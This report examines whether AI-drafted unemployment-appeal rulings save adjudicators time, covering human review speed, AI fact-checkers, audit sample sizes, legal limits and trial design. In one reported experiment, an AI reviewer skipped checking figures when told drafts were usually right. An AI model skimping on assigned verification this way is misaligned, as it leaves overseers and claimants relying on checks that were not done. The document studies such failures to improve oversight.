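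Referees could easily misjudge how often drafts contain mistakes, even if no one misleads them. Nevada's contract required the tool to be correct in 90% of cases, but that may refer mainly to outcomes. If so, a referee who takes it to mean that nine out of ten drafts have no mistakes will trust the tool too much, even if it performs exactly as the contract requires.

### Reviewers who were faster and still checked

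There is also good evidence that the savings don't come from reviewing less. Law students in the Los Angeles trial were faster and more accurate with AI. Their higher accuracy doesn't prove that they checked the tool's recommendations, because the tool alone was more accurate than students without it, and they could have matched it by accepting everything within seconds. But they corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes, so they seem to have saved time mainly by checking faster.

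Doctors have caught invented statements as well. A 2025 study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, included an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. We can't calculate a catch rate from a single invented statement, but five out of six is far better than the AI reviewer managed with a false error rate.

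The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, 58% of the notes left out the same item. The researchers take this to mean that the items mattered little, which may be right, but it could equally mean that doctors and AI systems overlook the same things. In that case, a doctor's review would be a weak safeguard against such omissions.

Older speech recognition software made far more mistakes, and reviewers removed most of them. *For the record*, a 2026 review of medical note-taking, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. But doctors can see that garbled dictation needs correcting, whereas a modern draft with one false sentence gives them much less reason to be suspicious.

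On the tasks that did suit GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and their quality scores were at least 30% higher. Quality scores don't count escaped errors, but there is no sign that the faster work was worse. However, consultants with AI were faster on both kinds of task, so they had no obvious signal that one of them called for a closer look. A referee who opens a draft is in the same position, because an absence case that looks simple may have a phone bill on page 14 that needs checking.

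### Schedules that leave no time to check

Even a referee who knows the true error rate needs time to act on it. Suppose a referee has eight hours a week for rulings, about what Colorado's schedule leaves outside hearings. A manager who thinks an AI draft takes 10 minutes to check could assign 48 rulings a week. If a full check takes 30 minutes, the referee must either check 16 drafts properly and sign the other 32 unread, or give each draft a third of the time it needs. Either way, the office will report an average of 10 minutes per ruling, and the manager's estimate will look correct because the schedule was based on it.

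An office is more likely to review less when it has a backlog or a deadline, because late rulings are easier to spot than wrong ones. Federal timeliness targets for unemployment appeals cover every case, while the federal quality review covers as few as 20 cases per state each quarter. If the share of rulings with a serious error doubled from 5% to 10%, the expected number in a sample of 20 would rise from one to two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

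Economic theory offers a broader reason to expect less checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, but verification takes human time, which limits how far its cost can fall. People adopted AI early for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they could verify a result in seconds. As AI takes on longer work, output grows faster than people's capacity to check it. Using unchecked output then becomes "privately rational", because whoever uses it keeps the gain while others bear much of the harm.

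Benefit appeals fit this description fairly well. The agency gains a closed case, and the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong ruling. Few agencies will see the full extent of that harm, since many claimants don't challenge a wrong ruling. Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to get harder over time, because people learn to judge work by doing it. Referees learn where the difficult findings are by writing hundreds of rulings, so one who has only reviewed AI drafts may not know.

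The theory is mainly about competing firms, however, and doesn't measure how anyone behaves. An unemployment agency earns nothing from a closed case and can't lose its claimants to a faster rival. Its referees have legal duties and professional reputations, and some will refuse to sign rulings they haven't checked. The argument is best read as a reason for an agency not to rely on incentives to keep checks thorough, since it can't show that the checks have already weakened.

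In 2025, two U.S. federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, each withdrew an error-filled order. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both acknowledged that the orders had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

The two orders are little evidence of how long a proper check takes, because the usual check didn't happen, and two cases can't show how often judges skip it. But both judges had a review procedure, and it didn't stop a draft from becoming a court order. Lawyers pointed out the mistakes within days in the Mississippi case and after about three weeks in the New Jersey case. An unemployment claimant without a lawyer might never notice that a ruling describes testimony nobody gave.

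## Can checking be made faster without being made weaker?

Some checking can be made faster without being made weaker. In one experiment, people who saw the relevant passages from a source took about a quarter less time to judge an AI's statements and caught at least as many errors. Other aids also saved time but made people worse at noticing wrong answers. Searching for omissions is harder to speed up because most aids start from what the draft contains.

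### Quotations first, ruling second

A drafting tool can write its text first and then look for passages that seem to support each sentence. The danger is that it finds a loose match for something the model made up. The tool that Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases in Los Angeles works in the opposite order:

1. Search software picks the four or ten pages of the file that seem most relevant to a legal requirement.
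2. A language model copies out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
3. Ordinary software looks for each quotation in the file, allowing for small differences, and discards any it can't find. It replaces the rest with the exact wording of the file.
4. The model writes its answer from the remaining quotations and links each one to its page.

Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which this order produced fewer unsupported claims than writing the text and citations together.

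The links save a referee from searching for the right page, and the matching step removes invented quotations. But a real quotation can still be cited for a false sentence. In the warehouse worker's case, the supervisor did mention a January warning, so a quotation about the warning would pass the matching step, and the model could still write that the worker "admitted" receiving it. A quotation can also match a transcript that is wrong.

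The page search can also cause omissions. If it doesn't pick the exhibit page with the phone bill, the model never receives that page. Worledge and colleagues rarely saw such failures during development, but their tool searches for evidence on seven requirements that they knew in advance. The decisive fact at a hearing may not be on any list made beforehand.

### Do people check faster or just accept faster?

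The best-known legal experiment is encouraging but only partly relevant. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 206 law students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Some students got AI highlighting, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Students without AI took 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting took just under 16, a saving of 30%, and were as accurate as the others. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both aids seemed to save less than those with highlighting alone.

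These highlights marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary, rather than linking to evidence. The students were also answering questions, not checking a draft, and they never saw the AI do badly, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish. Of the 100 complaints they considered, 58 met that standard. It is also unclear why the highlighting worked, since students did no better on questions whose answers it marked.

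Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test that is closer to a referee's task, because two attorneys had to check AI summaries against the complaints. The same kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that the complaint and the summary shared, which is more like a source link, saved no time. But because the test had only two attorneys, it is very weak evidence for either result.

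In a newer experiment that tested checking directly, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*) showed 162 members of the public 15 AI answers each about popular science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most similar to the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

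| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. People given passages took 28% less time than those given the full article, and the small difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. They seem to have caught slightly more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. A referee should welcome that trade-off, because a claimant can lose their benefits if the referee signs a false sentence, whereas doubting a true one takes a few minutes.

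Highlights had a worse effect in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), where 63 students judged whether an AI's answers were right. Some students saw colored highlights connecting facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, while others saw the same answers without highlights. Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, against 62 for those without. They recognized 84% of the right answers, against 79%, but only 55% of the wrong ones, against 72%.

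Perhaps a passage gives people something to check the answer against, while a highlight makes the answer look already checked. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) supports this explanation. Participants trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

A link strengthens a check only if the referee opens it, and busy referees may not. *PaperTrail* (2026) introduced an interface that matched the claims in an AI's answer with evidence from the source documents. Compared with ordinary citations, the interface made the 26 researchers who tried it trust the AI less, but they edited its text about as much. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen all hindered them. An agency might do better to print the quotation beside the sentence it supports, so that the referee sees it without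 clicking.

Even links that work well shorten only part of a full check. Suppose a draft has 40 statements that take a minute each to check, and links to source passages cut that time by 28%, from 40 minutes to about 29. The referee still needs 38 minutes to read the transcript of a one-hour hearing for omissions, so the full check falls from 78 minutes to 67, a saving of 14%. Links don't help find omissions because if the draft ignores the phone bill, for example, it has no sentence about the bill to link.

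An agency could also use the links to list every exhibit page that no sentence in the draft cites. Page 14 would be on that list. Many of the other pages would be irrelevant, so the referee would save time only on pages the draft already covers, but they would know where to look. None of these studies tested such a list.

### Leaving the disputed findings to the adjudicator

Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI for tasks where a person can confirm an answer faster than they could find it. Their results fit this advice, since AI saved the most time on facts scattered over many pages. Irons and colleagues found that the kind of help people had made no significant difference to their accuracy on short factual answers, such as the location of a study. For lists and summaries, people with an AI explanation were less accurate than those with the full article.

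A ruling contains both kinds of text, so an agency could divide the writing roughly like this:

| Part of the ruling | Time to find or write | Time to confirm | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the denial, appeal and hearing | Short | Seconds | Software, from the agency's records |
| Standard law on misconduct | Short | Seconds | A template |
| Order of events across many exhibits | Long | Short for each event | AI, with links |
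| Which witness to believe | Long | About as long | Adjudicator |
| Whether the conduct was misconduct | Varies | About as long | Adjudicator |

This division fits the New York advice that judges may delegate drafting but not the decision. It also leaves the adjudicator to write the findings that most depend on memory.

The savings may be modest, though. Much of the text that is quick to check is also quick to write, and many offices already have templates for it, as the police in Manchester did. If a ruling takes an hour and the referee spends 40 minutes on disputed findings, AI can save at most 20 minutes. The saving would be largest in cases with thick files, where putting events in order takes a lot of work.

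The division can also fail if the AI's part influences what the adjudicator writes. A chronology that leaves out the 7:10 phone call could lead a referee to write that the worker never gave notice. It would be safer for referees to write the disputed findings from their notes before opening the AI's chronology. They could then check the record wherever the two conflict.

### Can another AI do the checking?

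An agency could have a second AI system compare every statement in the draft with the record and flag the doubtful ones, so that the referee checks only those. Whether this is a good idea depends on how many false statements the system misses and how many true ones it flags.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a test of two systems on 495 claims that people had already compared with source documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims. Jev, a far cheaper model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, passed 23%. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells AI chatbots, so they aren't neutral evaluators. But they released their data and code, and stress that the cheaper system lets more errors through.

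The published totals imply that Astra also rejected 79 of the 297 supported claims, or 27%. Suppose it performs the same way on a draft with 40 statements, one of them false. It would flag about ten true statements and have an 86% chance of flagging the false one. The referee could then check about 11 statements in 11 minutes instead of all 40 in 40 minutes. Checking 11 statements at random would have only a 28% chance of finding the error.

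An AI checker would make spot checks much better, but it wouldn't replace a full check. The 14% figure may also be wrong for rulings, because the claims came from research collections and Astra had to give a verdict with little or no reasoning. Raising its effort setting only reduced the share of unsupported claims it passed to 13%, but Do Rosario and Atef didn't try prompting it to reason. On the other hand, the collections have been public for years, so either system may have been trained on them.

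AI checkers do better on simple facts. In an experiment by Lijo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 25 planted errors in financial briefs when it looked up all nine figures in each brief, but only 32% when it made one lookup per brief. An agency should therefore make the checker examine every statement, especially because the same model often skipped the check when Lijo told it that drafts were usually right.

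### Two systems can miss the same error

Adding another checker helps less than you would expect from the separate error rates. Astra passed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Jev passed 24 of those 28. If their mistakes had been unrelated, Jev would have passed only six or seven. An office that investigated every claim either system rejected would have caught only four more unsupported claims than with Astra alone, and would have had more false alarms.

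Some errors are probably hard for any current system to recognize. Others come from the record. If the drafter and the checker both work from a transcript with "did" in place of "didn't", the checker has no reason to object. Only a person or system that checks the recording can catch that mistake.

How the checker presents its results also matters. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read an AI explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, though they were the fastest group and as confident as the others. People would probably do better with a good checker, because the researchers had instructed a small model to justify each answer but told participants it would check whether the answer was correct. Still, the result is a reason to show the referee a flag and the relevant passage without an argument that the draft is right. The referee also should not treat the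 absence of a flag as proof that a statement is true.

A second AI could also read the whole record and list important evidence that the draft leaves out. This would speed up the search for omissions more directly than links do. If the list included the phone bill, the referee could confirm its importance in a minute or two. However, the tests by Do Rosario and Atef and by Lijo measured only errors in what a text contained. They don't show how often such a list would be complete, so a referee couldn't safely rely on a short or empty one.

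### Better drafts save time more slowly than they improve

The error rates of 2024's legal research tools are out of date. In an experiment Lijo ran in the second half of 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote 140 financial briefs without a wrong figure. Better drafts should need less checking, and Lijo uses a mathematical model to estimate how much less.

Let *q* be the probability that a draft contains an error, and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If the reviewer searches steadily, the chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Let *R* be the minutes needed to repair an error before signing, and *c* the minutes needed to deal with one that escapes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

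$$\frac{q}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c-R) > 1$$

The left side is the chance of finding the error in that minute, multiplied by the minutes saved by catching it. The reviewer should stop when it falls to one, which happens after

$$V^{*} = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}, \qquad q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

Here *q*† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and five hours to deal with it if nobody catches it. Then *q*† is 5/290, or about 1.7%.

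| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Rulings with an error after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.7 minutes | 1.7% |
| 20% | 12.3 minutes | 1.7% |
| 10% | 8.8 minutes | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.3 minutes | 1.7% |
| 2.5% | 1.9 minutes | 1.7% |
| 1% | None | 1% |

Each time the error rate halves, the reviewer saves the same three and a half minutes. Going from 40% to 20% saves no more checking time than going from 5% to 2.5%, though it removes far more errors from the drafts. More surprisingly, the errors in signed rulings (last column) don't fall as the model improves, because the reviewer checks less with each improvement. They fall only once the model is so good that the reviewer stops checking.

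Faster checking, by contrast, makes rulings more accurate. If source passages cut the average time to find an error by 28%, from 5 minutes to 3.6, *q*† falls to 1.2%. An agency that wants fewer missed errors may therefore gain more from good links to sources than from a new model.

The logarithm depends on the assumption about how people search, and Lijo found that it fails for some other search patterns. It also described individual AI reviews poorly, although the average across reviews rose with it. When Lijo told Sonnet the true error rate, Sonnet looked up all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews. It usually checked nothing at a 2% error rate and always checked everything from 10% upward.

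The model also measures everything in minutes, which leaves out harms such as a claimant's missed rent, and it assumes that the reviewer is allowed to stop early. If the law requires an adjudicator to compare every statement with the record, a better draft saves time on corrections but not on reading. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo points out that if experts still reviewed everything, the process could become at most 3.7 times faster, even if the AI produced perfect work instantly.

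### How many clean drafts justify dropping the check?

Once drafts of some type are good enough, checking each of them may waste time. To find out whether they are, an agency could fully check a sample. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* drafts in a row are free of errors is $(1-q)^k$. The agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *q* when this chance is at most 5%, which requires

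$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

For the 1.7% threshold, the auditors need to check about 173 drafts without finding an error. If they find one, they need to check roughly 275 in total.

A good model can easily fail this test. If 1% of its drafts contain an error, which is below the threshold, the chance of 173 clean drafts in a row is only 18%. The audit must also be a full check. If auditors overlook half of all errors, 173 apparently clean drafts show only that the error rate is below about 3.4%.

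The federal quality review covers 20 or 40 cases a quarter. At that pace, an audit of 173 drafts would take between one and a bit over two years. The agency may well have replaced the model by then, and evidence about the old model wouldn't establish how reliable the new one is. The agency would also need a separate sample for each type of case, since a model that never errs on late appeals may still misread testimony about misconduct.

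Lijo's 140 briefs, for example, didn't need checking. Sonnet reviewed 20 of them, looked up every figure and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. None of the 140 briefs had errors, so the error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%.

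But 140 clean drafts wouldn't have been enough for the 1.7% threshold, and several briefs drew on the same companies' filings, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 140 independent tests would be. The task was also unusually easy to audit because Lijo had the correct figures and could score every brief by computer, whereas no answer key exists for whether a worker gave proper notice.

An agency could start where errors do little harm. If an error that gets past the check takes only an hour to fix, the threshold in Lijo's model rises to 10%, and 29 clean drafts are enough. Rulings that grant full benefits and that no employer contests might qualify. The Social Security Administration's rules on listening to recordings already make a similar distinction.

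### Would the law allow an unchecked signature?

Williams cites a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion that lets lawyers verify an AI tool's output less thoroughly if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A long series of clean audits could be such a basis. But the opinion is about lawyers. An opponent and a judge will normally read a lawyer's filings, whereas an adjudicator's ruling takes effect unless someone appeals.

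The rules for people who decide cases are stricter. New York's advice to judges makes no exception for tools that have done well in tests. Under *Morgan*, officials must appraise the evidence themselves, and a low error rate shows only that the AI's findings are usually right. A Nevada referee who didn't preside at the hearing and signed a draft without any check would almost certainly break the state's rule on reviewing the tape or transcript.

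The answer is less certain for a referee who did preside. They heard the evidence, and if they decided the disputed facts and the outcome before opening the draft, they could argue that they met the standard in *Morgan* even without comparing each sentence with the record. That argument is much weaker if the AI proposed the findings and the referee signed them unread, because nobody with authority to decide the case would have considered those findings. An agency that wants to drop some checks could therefore more easily justify dropping them for the procedural history than for a disputed fact, such as whether the worker called her supervisor.

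## What would an agency have to measure to show a real saving?

An agency would have to measure how much staff time each AI-drafted ruling takes and how often the issued ruling is wrong, and compare both with the same figures for rulings that adjudicators write themselves. Errors are harder to measure than time, because detecting a rise in wrong rulings from 5% to 8% would require auditing about 1,060 rulings in each group, and most US states currently audit 80 a year.

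### A trial for unemployment appeals

A trial could work like this:

1. The referee holds the hearing as usual, without knowing who will write the ruling.
2. When the hearing ends, a computer randomly assigns the case to AI drafting or ordinary writing.
3. Software logs the referee's time on the case until the signature. Other staff log theirs, including time spent screening drafts, correcting transcripts and running the tool.
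4. An auditor who doesn't know which group the case was in does a full check of the issued ruling. A second auditor repeats some of the checks, which gives an idea of how much the first one misses.
5. For at least a year, the agency records appeals, reversals and remands (cases that a higher body sends back), and the staff time they take.

The computer assigns the case after the hearing because a referee who expects an AI draft might take fewer notes. In everyday use referees would expect one, so the agency could assign some cases before the hearing to find out whether expecting a draft makes a difference.

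Each referee should write some rulings with AI and some without, so that a fast referee speeds up both groups. The agency should also count every case in its assigned group, even if the referee throws the draft away and starts again. Otherwise the AI group's results would leave out the worst drafts.

The agency must also decide in advance whether to report the average percentage change per ruling or the change in total time. Suppose AI lengthens the work on three short rulings from 15 minutes each to 20, and shortens it on one long ruling from 180 minutes to 120. The average change per ruling is a 17% increase, but total time falls from 225 minutes to 180, a saving of 20%. Lijo recommends comparing totals, which a manager needs to plan staff hours. Totals are sensitive to extreme values, though, so the agency also needs a rule for files left open overnight.

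Suppose the trial finds that AI saves 30 minutes of total staff time per ruling before the decision goes out, but adds three wrong rulings per hundred. That saves 3,000 minutes per hundred rulings, so the agency breaks even if each additional wrong ruling later takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of staff time. The follow-up in step 5 would show whether wrong rulings take more time than that, but it would not measure the harm to claimants, such as being unable to pay the rent.

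### How many rulings would the agency have to audit?

If $p_1$ is the share of wrong rulings without AI and $p_2$ the share with it, the number of audits needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 5% and 8%, the formula gives about 1,060.

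| Wrong rulings with AI, if 5% are wrong without it | Audits per group | Audits per group if auditors miss half of the wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 140 | 290 |
| 10% | 430 | 900 |
| 8% | 1,060 | 2,190 |
| 6% | 8,160 | 16,790 |

At 90 minutes per audit, 2,120 audits would take 3,180 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If AI drafting saves 30 minutes per ruling, the agency would recover those hours after 6,360 AI-drafted rulings. That seems reasonable for a large state, but a small one might need to share a trial with other states.

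The last column of the table matters because auditors also get tired and miss errors. As Lijo points out, an audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups makes the difference look smaller but can't create one. The audit is more misleading if auditors are better at finding one kind of error. For example, it will favor the AI if auditors find false statements more easily than omissions and AI drafts contain more omissions.

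Even the full trial would leave a good deal of uncertainty about how many extra errors come with the time saved. A measured increase of three percentage points in the error rate would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points either way, so the time lost per extra error that would cancel the saving could be anywhere from 10 to 55 hours.

After the trial, managers will want to know which types of case suit the tool, and they could easily pick types that did well by chance. Lijo simulated 200 kinds of task, with ten AI drafts of each and an 80% chance that any draft was right. For 38% of the kinds, at least nine of the ten drafts were right. The AI appeared to be 93% reliable on those kinds, although its true accuracy was still 80%. An agency that finds a promising type of case should test it again on new cases before it relaxes any checks.

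### Programmers who were slower and felt faster

A trial with programmers suggests that referees could be badly wrong about how much time the tool saves them, although asking them would be much cheaper than measuring it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

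The programmers had also reported the task times themselves. So people can record how long a task took and still misjudge how long it would have taken without AI. An agency without timing software could reasonably ask referees to log their minutes, but not to estimate how much time they saved.

The misjudgment is better established than the slowdown. METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalyzed the data with a method better suited to so few people, and the new interval just included zero. Even if AI had no effect on the programmers' speed, they were wrong to think it had saved them 20% of their time.

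Some work may also have moved to a later stage. Other programmers normally review new code before a project accepts it, and Lijo calculates that fixes after this review took 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The equivalent in appeals is time spent on remands, which an agency would miss if it stopped measuring when a ruling was signed.

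The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new participants, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers too.

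In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a real speedup. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. This estimate measures research progress, not minutes per task, but it makes a general slowdown among programmers hard to believe today.

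An unemployment agency could avoid much of METR's selection problem because it assigns the cases, so referees can't keep the difficult ones out of the trial. Referees could still leave the rulings they have to write without AI until last, so cases in both groups need the same deadlines.

### Figures that improve when checking gets worse

The share of drafts that referees approve is an especially poor measure. Suppose 90% of drafts are right. Referees who catch every bad draft will approve 90%. If they catch only half of the bad ones, they will approve 95%, and if they sign everything, they will approve 100%. An agency that sees approvals rise from 90% to 95% can't tell whether the tool has improved or the referees are checking less carefully.

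Measuring drafting speed leaves out the referee's work, and a backlog can shrink because fewer people appeal, as Nevada's probably did. Counting output can also mislead. Becker and colleagues criticize studies that measure programmers' productivity in lines of code or completed tasks, because AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, and programmers can split one task into several. Referees can't easily split an appeal, but the number of rulings they issue also depends on how many hearings the office schedules.

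Appeal rates are more useful in a randomized trial than in a year-to-year comparison, because both groups face the same economy and rules, but they are still a weak signal. If only one wrong ruling in ten leads to a successful appeal, a rise in wrong rulings from 5% to 8% would raise reversals from 0.5% to 0.8%, and the agency would need about 11,300 rulings per group to detect it. A clearly written ruling may also persuade a claimant not to appeal, even if it is wrong. Tracking appeals is worthwhile because it costs the agency little and shows the consequences of some errors, but it can't replace the audit.

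### Did anyone open page 14?

An audit shows how many errors got through, but not whether referees were checking. An agency can test that by planting errors in a few drafts. In the warehouse worker's case, the agency could take an accurate draft and write that she "admitted" receiving the January warning, or delete the sentence about her phone bill. If the referee signs anyway, the software holds the ruling back and someone restores the correct text before it goes out.

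If referees catch 12 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. That result would still show that many drafts aren't getting a full check, or that the full checks aren't working.

Planted errors can't show how often real drafts are wrong, and they may be easier to spot than real errors. When Lijo's AI reviewer looked up at least one figure per brief, it caught 89% of the wrong figures that belonged to another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. An agency could therefore largely determine its catch rate by choosing which errors to plant. It also can't plant a kind of error that nobody there has thought of, and the worst omission may be one of those.

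How often errors are planted also matters. Lijo cites research on visual search in which people often missed rare targets. If every fifth draft contains a planted error, referees will keep finding mistakes and may check more carefully than they normally would. Planting errors in thirty drafts out of a thousand would be closer to ordinary work with a good tool. Referees who know about the test may also check more carefully. That is a decent reason to keep the test running permanently, but the result then applies only to referees who expect to be tested.

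Logs of review time can help show whether referees search the record for omissions, without anyone altering a draft. If they do, their checks should take longer after long hearings, because each hour of testimony takes about 38 minutes to read. If checks take 12 minutes after a 20-minute hearing and 14 minutes after a three-hour one, the referees can't have read the longer transcript, which would take nearly two hours. Long hearings also tend to produce long drafts, so the agency should compare drafts of similar length.

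The time a referee has a file open can be misleading. A referee with good notes may know exactly where to look in a long record, and a file can stay open for an hour while the referee is at lunch. Logs of which pages the referee opened are harder to misinterpret. If the referee never opened page 14 of the worker's exhibits, during the hearing or afterwards, they didn't check the phone bill on that page. The agency should keep the same logs for rulings that referees write themselves, since referees don't reread everything in those cases either.

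### Would the federal measures detect a fall in accuracy?

States already report to the federal government on the speed and quality of their unemployment appeals. Neither measure would reliably reveal a moderate rise in wrong rulings.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972), a state complies if it issues at least 60% of first-level appeal decisions within 30 days of the appeal and at least 80% within 45 days. The standard responds to a 1971 Supreme Court case about delays in paying benefits. Wrong decisions count toward these percentages as much as correct ones.

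The quality review looks more promising because it covers the written ruling, though the ruling accounts for only 45 of the 192 points a case can earn. A case passes with 85% of the points possible. The review's 2011 handbook is still in use, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 20-11*, which introduced it, remains active.

Suppose a referee ran the warehouse worker's hearing perfectly and then signed the bad draft. The case could lose nine points for the false "admitted," which is an unsupported finding. For the missing phone call, it could lose up to nine for incomplete findings and six for reasoning that ignores the worker's argument. It would still score 168 out of 192, or 87.5%, and pass. The U.S. Department of Labor treats five of the 31 criteria as critical to a fair hearing, so a bad score on any of them should concern managers even if the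 case passes. Those five cover incomplete findings but not unsupported ones. Evaluators scoring the reasoning are "not to second guess the decision."

Even a full year's sample is too small to reliably show a modest rise in wrong rulings. *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* (2019), a Labor Department statement on its statistical methods, reports that Nevada, like most states, scored 80 cases in 2018, and that the margin of error on the share that pass is 8.8 percentage points. If wrong rulings rose from 5% to 8%, the expected number in a year's sample would rise from 4 to 6.4. Even if evaluators recognized every wrong ruling, they would have a 22% chance of finding four or fewer, which would look like no increase.

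In its award entry, Nevada DETR lists case consistency and equity as "Significantly Improved", but provides no quality scores or error rates. The department doesn't seem to have published its federal quality scores alongside its claims for the tool, though it has to report them every quarter.

The agency could publish the scores for unsupported and incomplete findings separately for AI-drafted and ordinary rulings. With 40 rulings of each kind a year, that comparison would have a good chance of revealing a rise in wrong rulings only if the rate went from 5% to nearly 30%.
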